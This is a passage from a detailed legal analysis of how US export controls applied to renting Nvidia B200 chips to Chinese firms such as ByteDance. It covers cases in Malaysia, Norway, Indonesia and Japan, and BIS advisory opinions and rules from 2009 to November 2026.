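Aivres, which was to supply the servers for the Malaysian cluster, is harder to classify than ByteDance. It is based in California, but The Wall Street Journal has reported that Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns about a third of it. BIS added Inspur Group to the Entity List in March 2023 and six of its subsidiaries in March 2025, but Aivres was not one of them.

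A one-third stake would have been too small to trigger the affiliates rule, even if the rule had been in force, unless other listed companies held enough of the remaining shares. It also would not normally make Inspur the ultimate parent. But a minority shareholder can sometimes control a company by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the directors, and the headquarters test might then apply. The wording does not specify how much influence is enough.

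Aivres's role in the deal also matters. The Entity List mainly restricts transactions in which a listed company buys, receives or uses the goods, and Aivres was to assemble the racks and pass them on to Aolani. Delivering the chips to Aivres in California would not have been an export, but sending them to a factory that Aivres ran abroad would have been, and Nvidia would then have had to know whether Aivres had a Chinese parent. If Inspur held a controlling stake in Aivres, such a shipment could have needed a licence in March 2026, even though the affiliates rule was suspended.

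Nvidia says it clears every cloud partner, but that assurance does not cover who owns the manufacturer between Nvidia and the cloud partner.

### Five possible buyers in March 2026

The table applies these rules to five companies that might have tried to buy B200s for delivery in Malaysia. It follows the position BIS confirmed in May 2026, so it leaves out the worldwide requirement BIS had promised not to enforce against other buyers. It also assumes none of the five was on the Entity List.

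| Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Beijing | Yes | Its headquarters are in China, and delivery in Malaysia does not change that. |
| ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary | Yes | Its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Some exporters doubted that BIS was enforcing this. |
| Aolani | No | Its headquarters are in Singapore and it has no known Chinese parent. |
| A Singapore firm with Chinese minority investors | Usually no | A minority stake does not by itself create a Chinese parent. Control by other means might. |
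| A Singapore firm secretly controlled from China | Yes | The real parent or headquarters count, whatever the company's papers say. |

Whether Aolani needed a licence depends on the meaning of "for" in the headquarters test, which covers chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered entity. Aolani was reportedly acquiring the chips so that ByteDance could use them. It needed no licence if the chips were "for" the company that would own and operate them, but if they were "for" the company that would use them, it needed one just as ByteDance would have to buy them itself. The industry took the first view, which depended on treating a company that rents chips differently from one that buys them.

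Neoclouds need outside capital, and some of it may come from Chinese minority investors, which can make it hard to tell whether a neocloud has a Chinese parent. A Chinese fund with a tenth of the shares and no seat on the board would not be a parent, but a Chinese company with 45 per cent of the shares, the right to choose the chief executive and a contract for all the computing power might be one in practice. In the second case, an exporter could ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence to be safe.

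The secretly controlled firm is legally the clearest case but the hardest to detect. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is suspected of being one. Under the original § 744.23, a seller broke the rule only if it knew or had reason to know of the Chinese connection, so it could not protect itself by declining to look. The test for B200s later moved to § 742.6, whose requirements normally apply whether or not the seller knows the facts. On paper, this left a deceived seller worse off, although BIS would probably still consider what the seller knew when deciding on a penalty.

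BIS has told exporters that, before dealing with a new customer for advanced chips, they should check when it was incorporated and trace its ownership to see whether it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a place of concern. An incorporation date after October 2022, when the first chip controls appeared, deserves attention because someone may have created the company to get around them. Aolani dates from late 2023, so it would have drawn this attention. Its date is weak evidence of evasion, though, because most neoclouds are young and the boom in demand for AI chips began at about the same time as the controls.

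Fronts for listed companies face a further prohibition, whatever the size of any shareholding. According to *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, General Prohibition 10 of the EAR applies when there is reason to know that a company is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed entity to help with an unauthorised transaction. This prohibition is separate from the affiliates rule, so a listed company could not use the rule's suspension to buy chips through a shell in which it held 49 per cent.

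### Nscale's tenant in Norway

A ByteDance subsidiary has rented chips in Europe that it could not have bought. On 18 September 2026, Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a share listing in New York. Nscale warned investors that a few customers supplied much of its revenue, but did not name the largest. Five days later, the Financial Times reported that Nscale's largest customer in 2025 was ByteDance, through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.

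Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, traced the arrangement through Nscale's filings. Spring's name appears in a $105 million loan agreement filed as an exhibit to an earlier draft of the registration papers. Macquarie Bank acted as agent for the lenders, and the loan financed 2,304 B200s at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement refers to a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company, which the parties first signed on 12 June 2025 and restated that September. Neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance, so the link between Spring and its parent comes from the Financial Times's reporting.

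Spring supplied 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. That was about $24 million of $33 million. Nscale's revenue rose to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, and Dina cites Fortune's finding that the largest customer provided 52 per cent of it. That is about $73 million, three times what Spring paid in all of 2025. The prospectus does not name this customer either, and it may not have been Spring.

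The Norwegian cluster was about a sixteenth the size of the one the Journal reported in Malaysia, but the legal structure was much the same. A company from outside China owned the chips and ran them in a country where no licence was needed, and ByteDance paid to use them. The loan agreement also suggests how a small neocloud can afford such hardware. Nscale borrowed about $45,600 per chip, and having a customer as large as ByteDance would have reassured a lender. Aolani may have financed its racks similarly.

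The headquarters test applies even in Norway, a NATO member and one of the 18 partners whose companies the AI Diffusion Rule would have favoured. The destination itself raised no concern, but if Spring had tried to buy the same 2,304 chips and install them in the same building, the seller would still have needed a licence because Spring's ultimate parent is in Beijing. The Financial Times reported that renting them was legal.

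On 1 December 2026 the newspaper reported that Nscale's business with China was larger than this one contract, with about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent (AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026). The figure comes from unnamed sources. It is about ninety times Nscale's total revenue in 2025, but it presumably covers several years of rent, some of which may never fall due.

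EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the deals are at different stages. ByteDance's leases are for capacity in Norway and Iceland. Tencent plans to lease capacity in Indonesia with about 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GB300s. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs, so Tencent could be getting 6,000 GPUs or, if the figure counts modules, 12,000. Nscale also discussed a lease with Alibaba, but there is no sign that they concluded one.

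Nvidia both invests in Nscale and supplies it, so it stood to gain from these leases even though it would have needed a licence to sell the chips to the tenants. By the time the report appeared, a rule that took effect on 19 November had applied the same headquarters test to large tenants, as Morrison Foerster explains. Nscale's agreements now face review under that rule.

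## Why renting computing power was not treated as an export

ByteDance needed a licence to buy a B200 anywhere in the world, but not to use one that belonged to Aolani. The EAR control what people do with goods, software and technology, and since 2009 BIS had held that a company selling computing time does not send its customer any of these. No regulation expressly allowed a Chinese company to rent a cluster in Malaysia. The industry relied instead on the EAR's definitions and on three letters that BIS wrote between 2009 and 2014, years before anyone planned a cluster of this kind.

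### What the EAR mean by export, reexport and transfer

The EAR apply to items, which can be commodities (physical goods), software or technology. Technology here means information for developing, producing or using something, such as a blueprint or an unpublished manual. Sending an item somewhere or passing it on counts as an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and may need a licence.

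Under § 734.13, an export is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", by any means. Flying a rack from California to Kuala Lumpur and emailing a controlled chip design there are both exports. The definition also covers giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Letting a foreign person use a machine is not a deemed export unless doing so reveals technology or source code.

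Under § 734.14, a reexport is the shipment or transmission of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, such as shipping a rack from Taiwan to Malaysia.

Under § 734.16, an in-country transfer is "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country, and it can happen without anything moving. If Aolani sold its racks to ByteDance in place, the end user would change and the headquarters test would require a licence. Keeping the chips in Malaysia therefore ruled out an export or reexport to China, but did not by itself rule out a transfer to ByteDance.

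The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A buyer normally does both, but under the Malaysian plan, Aolani would receive the chips and ByteDance would run its programs on them.

Aolani's legal position depended on keeping the hardware and selling ByteDance a service. A company that ships a machine abroad on loan or lease exports it, just as a seller does. If Aolani had delivered the racks to a ByteDance building under a lease, ByteDance would have received them and Aolani would have needed a licence.

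Congress put very similar definitions into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that gives BIS its powers. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, traces the EAR's idea of an export to a time when companies shipped goods and kept computers on their own premises.

### Three letters about cloud computing

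BIS issues an advisory opinion when a company describes an activity and asks how the EAR apply to it. In October 2008 an unnamed company asked about cloud computing and grid computing, an older arrangement in which customers share many loosely connected machines. It mainly asked whether selling computing capacity came under the EAR if the provider sent the customer no controlled software or technology.

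BIS replied on 13 January 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It gave two other answers that later mattered to companies renting out AI chips. The provider was not the exporter of data that customers produced and sent abroad, because the customers were the main beneficiaries of the export. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS warned, however, that some services connected with weapons needed a licence even if nobody exported anything.

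The next opinion, listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", followed on 11 January 2011. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that a cloud provider needed no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who might see controlled data stored by customers, because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' technology. Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that both opinions left customers responsible for compliance. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the 2009 opinion's logic "a bit at odds" with the normal way of thinking about exports.

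In September 2014 another unnamed inquirer asked BIS about online shops whose customers run an application on the shop's server and never download it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dated 13 November, applied the 2009 reasoning to software. The foreign user sends in data and receives processed data, so there is no export of software, although there may be an export of technology. BIS also saw no basis for requiring a licence if foreign governments that could not freely receive certain encryption software used it on a server in the United States.

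DeButts (2014), writing the following month, thought the letter completed the explanation of how providers could lawfully serve customers across borders without export authorisation. The law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that, before November 2026, US controls did not stop data centres from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence.

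### The argument applied to Malaysia

The case for renting to ByteDance without a licence had four steps:

1. Apart from a few restrictions on services, the EAR require licences only for exporting, reexporting or transferring items.
2. Aolani owns the chips and keeps them in Malaysia.
3. ByteDance sends in programs and data and gets results back, but receives no chip and no controlled software or technology.
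4. Nobody therefore exports, reexports or transfers a controlled item to ByteDance, and Aolani needs no licence to rent to it.

This argument covers only the rental, not the earlier shipment of the racks to Aolani. That shipment was an export or reexport under any interpretation, at least for racks subject to the EAR. Whether it needed a licence depended on whom the chips were "for", so even a lawful rental contract could be evidence that they were really for ByteDance.

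For years, BIS acted as if renting computing power was not an export. When it published the headquarters test in October 2023, it also asked for public comments on how to deal with Chinese companies that used advanced chips through cloud services. It would have had less reason to ask if it had thought the new test already covered them. Members of Congress read the law the same way. Latham & Watkins quotes Senator Dave McCormick as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign developers train models remotely on advanced chips. But McCormick was promoting a bill to give BIS that power, so he had a reason to describe the gap as wide.

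### Whether a sole tenant becomes the end user

If ByteDance had reserved all 500 racks for most of their useful life, it would have had a great deal of control over the chips, with its engineers deciding what each one did from hour to hour. In the everyday sense, ByteDance would have been the user. BIS has used similar language for tenants, and its January 2026 rule on H200s called the renters whom exporters had to list "remote end users", according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

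Under the EAR, an end user has to receive the item as well as use it. A customer who rents computing power uses the chips but does not receive them, however long the rental lasts. ByteDance could not have moved the racks, sold them or taken one apart to study it, and Aolani could have cut off its access. BIS's 2009 opinion supports this reading, because it told cloud providers that they need not ask about customers' nationality. BIS could hardly have said that if the customers counted as end users, since exporters have to know who their end users are.

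The AI Diffusion Rule gives this view some further support. Its exception for small orders set a yearly limit for each ultimate consignee, the party abroad that receives the goods. For this purpose, the ultimate consignee was "the entity that owns the items", according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS would therefore have counted a neocloud's chips against the neocloud's limit rather than its tenants'. However, the exception defined a consignee, not an end user, and BIS never enforced the rule.

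A seller could have faced a problem under the headquarters test even if ByteDance was not an end user. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*, says the original test applied when the exporter knew that an item was "destined for an entity" headquartered in China. If a neocloud orders 500 racks only because ByteDance has promised to rent all of them, the racks are arguably destined for ByteDance, even though the neocloud will own them.

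The rule's example, a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, suggests a narrower meaning, because BIS had in mind a company that owns the machines rather than one that rents them. A rule can apply beyond its example, but BIS knew about remote access when it wrote the example and could easily have mentioned companies that rent machines.

The order of the purchase and the lease also matters. If a neocloud buys chips for the general market and ByteDance rents them a year later, nobody can argue that the original shipment was destined for ByteDance. The only remaining objection is that the lease changed the end user. If the lease comes first, critics can raise both objections, and the seller may also know about the tenant. The Journal reported ByteDance's plans in Malaysia while Aolani was still arranging to deploy the racks, so the lease, or at least an understanding, quite possibly came first.

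The wording of the EAR and BIS's own conduct favor the view that a tenant with no possession of the chips was not their end user and that the chips were not destined for it. That view is weakest where the tenant agreed to a long, exclusive lease before the chips shipped. No court appears to have decided the question. Nvidia or Aolani could have described the actual contract to BIS and asked for an advisory opinion, but neither has said publicly that it did.

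### What reaches the tenant over the network

A tenant receives some software and information from its provider. In 2009 BIS distinguished between software and information that were subject to the EAR and those that were not. Publicly available software is not subject to the EAR, so a provider can send it freely. A provider that sends other software is exporting it, and one that sends unpublished manuals or gives technical advice may be exporting technology. Even then, the provider may not need a licence, because many items subject to the EAR can go to most customers without one.

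Exports of this kind can happen by accident. According to National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance*, some cloud services load software into the memory of the customer's computer to run faster, and this counts as sending the software even if the customer never notices.

Controls on software and technology are unlikely to have been a serious obstacle for ByteDance. Anyone can download much of the software that programmers use with Nvidia's chips, and the strictest technology controls cover how to design and manufacture the chips, which instructions for logging in and starting a job don't reveal. If Aolani's engineers passed on confidential Nvidia documents while helping ByteDance tune its models, the licence requirement would apply to those documents, but it would not turn the whole rental into an export of chips.

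Uploading data to the cluster can itself be an export. If a ByteDance engineer in San Jose uploads controlled source code to Malaysia, ByteDance is responsible for exporting it from the United States. In 2016, BIS introduced an exemption for unclassified technology and source code that stay encrypted from end to end and are not intentionally stored in a Country Group D:5 country, according to Latham & Watkins. The exemption helps more with storage than with training a model, because data generally has to be decrypted before chips can process it.

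Under the same 2016 rules, an export of encrypted controlled technology can take place later, when its owner gives someone abroad the "access information", such as a password. A password to Aolani's cluster would have unlocked computing power, for which the EAR had no equivalent provision.

The results of the computing might matter most, because ByteDance could train a model in Malaysia, copy its weights to Beijing and run it there on other chips. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but BIS was not enforcing it in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule deleted it. In any case, BIS had told providers in 2009 that they did not export what their customers computed.

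A more basic objection is that using something remotely can be as good as having it. When BIS published its 2014 letter, Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server and uses it exactly as if it were on a hard drive at home. BIS could reply that this user cannot copy the program, alter it or pass it on.

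That reply works less well for AI chips. BIS restricted them because of what China could do with them, such as train models for military use, and a remote tenant can do the same computing as an owner. ByteDance's access is less secure than an owner's, because the United States could press Aolani to cut it off but could not switch off a cluster in China. But while the lease lasts, ByteDance has the capability the controls were meant to deny it, so BIS's position on renting fitted the wording of the EAR much better than the purpose of the chip controls.

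### From the 2009 letter to a cluster for one customer

BIS ended its 2009 letter by warning that "any deviation" from the facts the company had described might change its obligations. The Malaysian plan differed from those facts in several ways.

| | Facts given to BIS in 2008 | Reported plan for Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Linked computers, sometimes of different kinds and far apart | About 500 racks of one type |
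| Customers | Many, sharing whatever capacity was free | ByteDance, possibly alone |
| What the provider knew | Not which application a customer ran | Who the tenant was, and perhaps little about its programs |
| Matching a user to a machine | Impossible | Easy, if ByteDance had the racks to itself |

BIS's main answer did not depend on any of these facts, because a provider sends its customers no hardware, no matter how many customers it has or whether it knows which machine each one is using. It is therefore reasonable to apply the same logic to a cluster for one tenant, although Latham & Watkins caution that the opinions are "fact-specific" and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

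Another answer in the letter did depend on shared machines. An exception in the EAR called APP let companies export certain computers without applying for a licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. The company had asked whether this condition applied to cloud providers. BIS said it did, even though the cloud service itself was outside the EAR. It exempted pooled systems, where nobody could tell which user had reached which machine. A provider with a separate cluster for each customer could not have claimed this exemption.

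APP did not restrict ByteDance, because China was not on its list of five countries. But the answer shows that BIS could control renting without calling it an export, by allowing the export of a computer on condition that certain people never used it. The condition would then bind the owner. BIS set a similar condition in January 2026 for H200s going to China, but not for chips going to Malaysia.

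### From a chatbot query to owning the racks

The difference between using a chip and acquiring one is clearest in a series of cases in which a Chinese user has increasing control over B200s in Malaysia.

When someone in Shanghai types a question into a chatbot running on the chips, they use part of a machine for a few seconds and choose neither the machine nor the program. If this were an export of the chip, almost any visit to a foreign website would be an export of the server hosting it. BIS's opinions clearly put such use outside the EAR.

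An engineer who rents a shared server for an hour and uploads a program decides what the chips compute, but the provider can give the server to another customer when the hour ends. This arrangement is close to the one the company described to BIS in 2008, and it needed no licence for the same reason.

Under the reported Malaysian plan, ByteDance would probably lease a whole cluster for several years, decide everything the chips compute and be their only user. Aolani would still own the racks, control the building and be able to disconnect ByteDance. By the reasoning of the 2009 letter, such a lease was still a service, and the industry treated it as one, but the arguments about end users and destination begin to matter in this case.

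ByteDance might also pay for the racks in advance. Payment alone would not make it the end user, since customers prepay for many services and a bank that finances a cluster does not become its user. But the more of the cost ByteDance covers, the less risk Aolani takes and the more Aolani resembles a purchasing agent. Other contract terms could then decide the matter. If ByteDance chose the equipment and could buy it for a token sum when the lease ended, BIS would have a strong argument that the chips had been destined for ByteDance from the start. That argument would be much weaker if Aolani could rent the racks to someone else after a few years and keep the income. Nobody has disclosed who was paying for the Malaysian cluster, so prepayment by ByteDance cannot be ruled out.

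In the last case, called colocation, ByteDance buys the racks and rents only floor space, electricity and cooling. The seller then needs a licence because it is supplying a company headquartered in China, even if the chips stand in the same hall and Aolani's staff do the same work as before.

The exclusive lease would give ByteDance the same computing power as owning the racks. But a licence was required only once ByteDance acquired the hardware, or perhaps somewhat earlier if the lease was effectively a purchase.

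### INF Tech in Indonesia and Tencent in Japan

Two earlier deals show that companies were already applying this reasoning to large, dedicated clusters. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia to a data centre in Jakarta. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the server maker that is also part of the Malaysian plan. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks, each containing 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat's customer for the computing power was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

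According to the Journal, INF Tech was already lined up as the customer when Indosat bought the racks. The sale to Indosat needed a licence if "destined for" refers to the company whose demand led to the order, which was INF Tech, but not if it refers to the company that takes delivery, which was Indosat. The companies evidently followed the second reading.

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, was using Blackwell chips in Japan. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved into AI data centres from marketing software. Tencent had reportedly secured access to most of Datasection's roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips through an intermediary, in a deal worth more than $1 billion.

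This deal was larger and came closer to giving one Chinese company a provider's entire stock of chips. The intermediary also separated the owner from the real user. Under the 2009 opinion, Datasection did not have to ask about its own customer's nationality, let alone the nationality of that customer's customer. The November 2026 rule deals with this by covering access that a data centre provides "directly or indirectly".

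Neither newspaper reported that the companies had broken US rules, and BIS does not seem to have objected publicly to either deal before the Malaysian plan became known. BIS's silence is only modest support for the companies' reading. It had good opportunities to warn the industry if it considered exclusive rentals unlawful, but it may have stayed silent for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff or a wish not to disturb trade talks. The deals are better evidence of what the industry believed. Within about two years, Nvidia's partners had sold Blackwell chips for two large clusters with Chinese users, and Aolani's plan followed the same pattern on a larger scale.

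### What BIS said in November 2026 about earlier rentals

In the preamble to its November 2026 rule requiring licences for large rentals, BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It added that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China.

These sentences may mean only that BIS already controlled purchases by Chinese companies and has now added rentals. They could also support the stronger claim that chips for a data centre built around a Chinese tenant were already "for" that tenant, in which case some earlier shipments broke the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns its clients that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier AI data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. It advises data-centre operators, cloud providers and chip designers to reassess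 their enforcement risk.

There are good grounds for disputing that renting computing power was an export, and several come from BIS itself. Since 2009, BIS had told providers that computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. Nothing in Crowell & Moring's account of BIS's May 2026 assurance to existing data-centre operators suggests that they had to turn Chinese tenants away.

The November rule is also evidence against the claim that such rentals already needed licences. BIS describes it as "establishing new rules" and "adding" a control. Data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue, and those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". If BIS had believed that all of these operators were breaking the law, it would more likely have threatened penalties for past conduct. In its press release,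 BIS (2026) said the rule was "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipment, which implies that the two had differed.

BIS would have a better case against particular deals than against rentals in general. The preamble cannot change what the EAR required when a rack was shipped, and a court would probably hesitate to punish a company for relying on a position BIS had held for 17 years. But BIS's opinions protect only providers that really were selling a service, not front companies or leases that disguised a sale. Aolani's legal risk therefore depends on terms that remain private, especially who paid for the racks and what ByteDance could do with them when the lease ended.

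## What a tenant was already forbidden to do

Before November 2026, ByteDance could rent chips in Malaysia for ordinary commercial work without anyone needing a licence, but some other uses would have required one. Most of these limits applied to the companies that supplied and ran the cluster, not to ByteDance, and depended on what those companies knew. For example, a weapons project on Aolani's cluster would generally have required a licence only if Nvidia, Aolani or the server maker Aivres knew or had reason to know about it.

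### End-use controls and knowledge

An end-use control requires a licence because of how an item will be used, whatever its destination. Part 744 of the EAR contains these controls, which lawyers call catch-alls because they can cover goods that otherwise need no licence. A shop can normally send a laptop to Malaysia without a licence from BIS, but it needs one if it knows that the customer will use the laptop to design a nuclear weapon.

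Under § 772.1, "knowledge" of a fact includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer this awareness when a company ignored what it had learned or deliberately avoided learning more. High probability is still a demanding standard. A company can know that some Chinese companies work for the military without knowing that a particular one will do so on particular machines.

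An end-use control depends on what the company knows when it ships or transfers the item. If a manufacturer delivers racks in good faith and their owner learns a year later that a tenant plans a weapons project, the delivery remains lawful. The owner may still need a licence to let the project go ahead, because a change of end use within one country is an in-country transfer even if the end user stays the same. An end-use control could therefore apply to a rented cluster whether or not the tenant counted as its end user.

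BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for a particular product or customer because it sees a risk of a forbidden use, without having to show knowledge. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed for that market, and cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS could have sent Nvidia a similar letter about Aolani. No such letter is public, but BIS does not normally publish them.

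### Weapons, military intelligence and supercomputers

Sections 744.2 to 744.4 cover nuclear weapons and some other nuclear work, long-range rockets and drones, and chemical and biological weapons. Section 744.5 covers nuclear propulsion for ships. A large cluster could help with several of these, for example by simulating a nuclear explosion or a missile's flight. If Aivres had known that ByteDance would run such simulations for the Chinese military, it would have needed a licence to ship the racks to Malaysia.

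Section 744.22 covers items that the sender knows are at least partly for a military-intelligence end user or end use in China and several other countries. The end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces. The end use is work, from design to repair, on military equipment meant to support such an organisation.

Much military computing falls outside these definitions. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says the Chinese military's uses for advanced chips include planning, logistics, radar and signals intelligence. Signals intelligence fits § 744.22 well, but logistics software for an ordinary army unit probably does not. In November 2026, BIS gave a longer list of dangers, including cyber-espionage and disinformation, neither of which has its own end-use control in §§ 744.2 to 744.5.

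The control on supercomputers dates from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chips. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A B200 performs roughly 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 35 of the Malaysian cluster's 500 racks would be enough to qualify as a supercomputer.

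However, § 744.23(a)(1) covers only supercomputers in China, Macau or another D:5 country, regardless of the tenant's nationality. BIS also could not easily have treated the Malaysian racks as part of a larger machine in China, because the whole system has to fit within the stated volume. The supercomputer control therefore did not apply, even though the deal involved a very large cluster for a Chinese company.

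### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) published a policy statement on how the catch-all controls apply to chips used to train AI models. It called the statement an update to its previous advisory opinions, but did not withdraw its view that renting out computing power is a service. According to the statement, a licence may be necessary in these situations:

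- A company ships advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country.
- Someone transfers chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training.
- A US person provides support or services, knowing that these may assist such training.

ByteDance's reported plans could fit the first description. But for every item on the list, BIS required a licence only if the supplier knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing that a Chinese company would train a model on the chips was not enough, so supplying them to ByteDance to train a commercial chatbot did not require a licence under this statement.

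The second situation is hard to apply to a rental. BIS refers to use "by the transferee", which suggests someone who receives the chips, and under the 2009 opinion a tenant receives none. But BIS also repeats that a change of end use is a transfer, so the statement more naturally covers an owner who knowingly lets an existing cluster be used for a forbidden project, even if the tenant never receives the chips.

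Renting through a subsidiary would not have let ByteDance avoid the restriction. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets training "for or on behalf of" a Chinese company to include indirect arrangements. If ByteDance's Singapore unit had signed the lease, any model it trained for its parent in Beijing would still have been for a company headquartered in China.

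The statement concerns only training, which BIS defines as feeding a model large amounts of data while using optimisation algorithms to assess and improve its results. The underlying regulations are not limited to training, so running a finished model (inference) for a missile programme could also need a licence.

Law firms disagreed more about how much the statement changed than about what it covered. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that BIS's guidance gives exporters knowledge and can therefore create licence requirements for otherwise unrestricted goods. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says, more cautiously, that the documents set new standards for what companies should know and check, though they are not regulations.

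BIS warned exporters that AI training could support weapons and military intelligence, so no exporter could claim to be unaware of the possibility. But a general warning does not establish a high probability that a particular company's model will have a military use. It mainly makes it harder for an exporter to excuse not following up on specific evidence.

BIS could also act without proving a violation. In the statement, BIS warns that it may add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models that "could support" these end uses for Chinese companies. That is easier to show than knowledge that a model will support them. The threat is serious for a neocloud because Nvidia would then need a licence to supply it with more chips.

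### Warning signs and attestations

The industry guidance that BIS published on the same day lists 11 warning signs of illegal diversion. One is that a cloud provider, wherever it is located, cannot affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. Aolani could not truthfully have affirmed this, because it was already leasing H100s to ByteDance. Another is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of Aolani because it was founded in late 2023.

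Other signs on the list include a residential delivery address for a large order, almost no online presence, and a data centre that cannot show it has enough power, cooling or space for the chips. No public evidence connects these signs with Aolani.

A seller who sees a warning sign has reason to ask more questions, and may go ahead with the sale if the answers resolve the concern. Before selling to a new neocloud with a known Chinese tenant, Nvidia would have had to ask what the tenant planned to do with the chips, as well as whether the tenant existed.

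BIS also recommended extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of power for servers containing advanced chips. A cluster of 36,000 GPUs would need about 72 megawatts at Aolani's average of about two kilowatts per GPU. BIS encouraged suppliers to visit such sites or use independent auditors, and to check that the end user had permission to operate there.

The most demanding recommendation was that suppliers ask cloud providers to attest that they were not giving anyone access to advanced chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The attestation had no military condition, so a provider training only commercial models for ByteDance could not honestly have signed it, even though it would not have broken the catch-all rules. BIS seems to have used voluntary checks to discourage rentals that it had not prohibited.

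Neither Nvidia nor Aolani has disclosed whether Aolani signed such an attestation. If it did, ByteDance's "research and development" in Malaysia would have had to exclude training for the attestation to be true. If Aolani declined, its refusal was a possible warning sign under the guidance. Nvidia could also have chosen not to ask for an attestation, since BIS described it as a suggestion, not a legal requirement.

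### Limits on US persons

Unusually, the limits on US persons in § 744.6 can cover services even when nobody ships anything. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to provide support that they know may assist the weapons or military-intelligence purposes described above. Support includes performing a contract, doing a job, and servicing or financing equipment.

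An American company that rented computing power to a Chinese missile laboratory would therefore need a licence for the service itself. BIS's 2009 warning about weapons-related services referred to this kind of rule. Because the limits apply to people, they would also have covered any racks in Malaysia outside US jurisdiction.

Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, so it is probably not a US person. Its American employees would be US persons wherever they worked. Nvidia is also a US person, as is Rafay, the Californian software company that has worked on Aolani's systems. ByteDance's engineers in San Jose and Seattle are US persons while they are in the United States. If one of these engineers knew that a training run in Malaysia was for Chinese military intelligence, they would need a licence to help with it, even if Aolani did not know.

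In October 2022 BIS extended its limits on US persons to cover work that supports the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. Running a finished B200 in Malaysia is not such work, so US persons needed no licence under either part of § 744.6 to help ByteDance with an ordinary commercial model.

### General Prohibition Ten

General Prohibition Ten (§ 736.2(b)(10)) could apply to ByteDance directly. It bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it, or is about to. A tenant uses the chips, so if ByteDance had known that Aolani's racks reached Malaysia unlawfully, it could have broken the rule by running its programs on them.

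The prohibition is also why the earlier argument about whom the racks were "for" still mattered after delivery. If BIS had shown that the racks were for ByteDance and needed a licence from the start, Aolani's continued use of them and Nvidia's repairs could have been further violations. The companies might have answered that they believed the shipment was lawful. BIS might have replied that the companies knew all the relevant facts and had misread the law.

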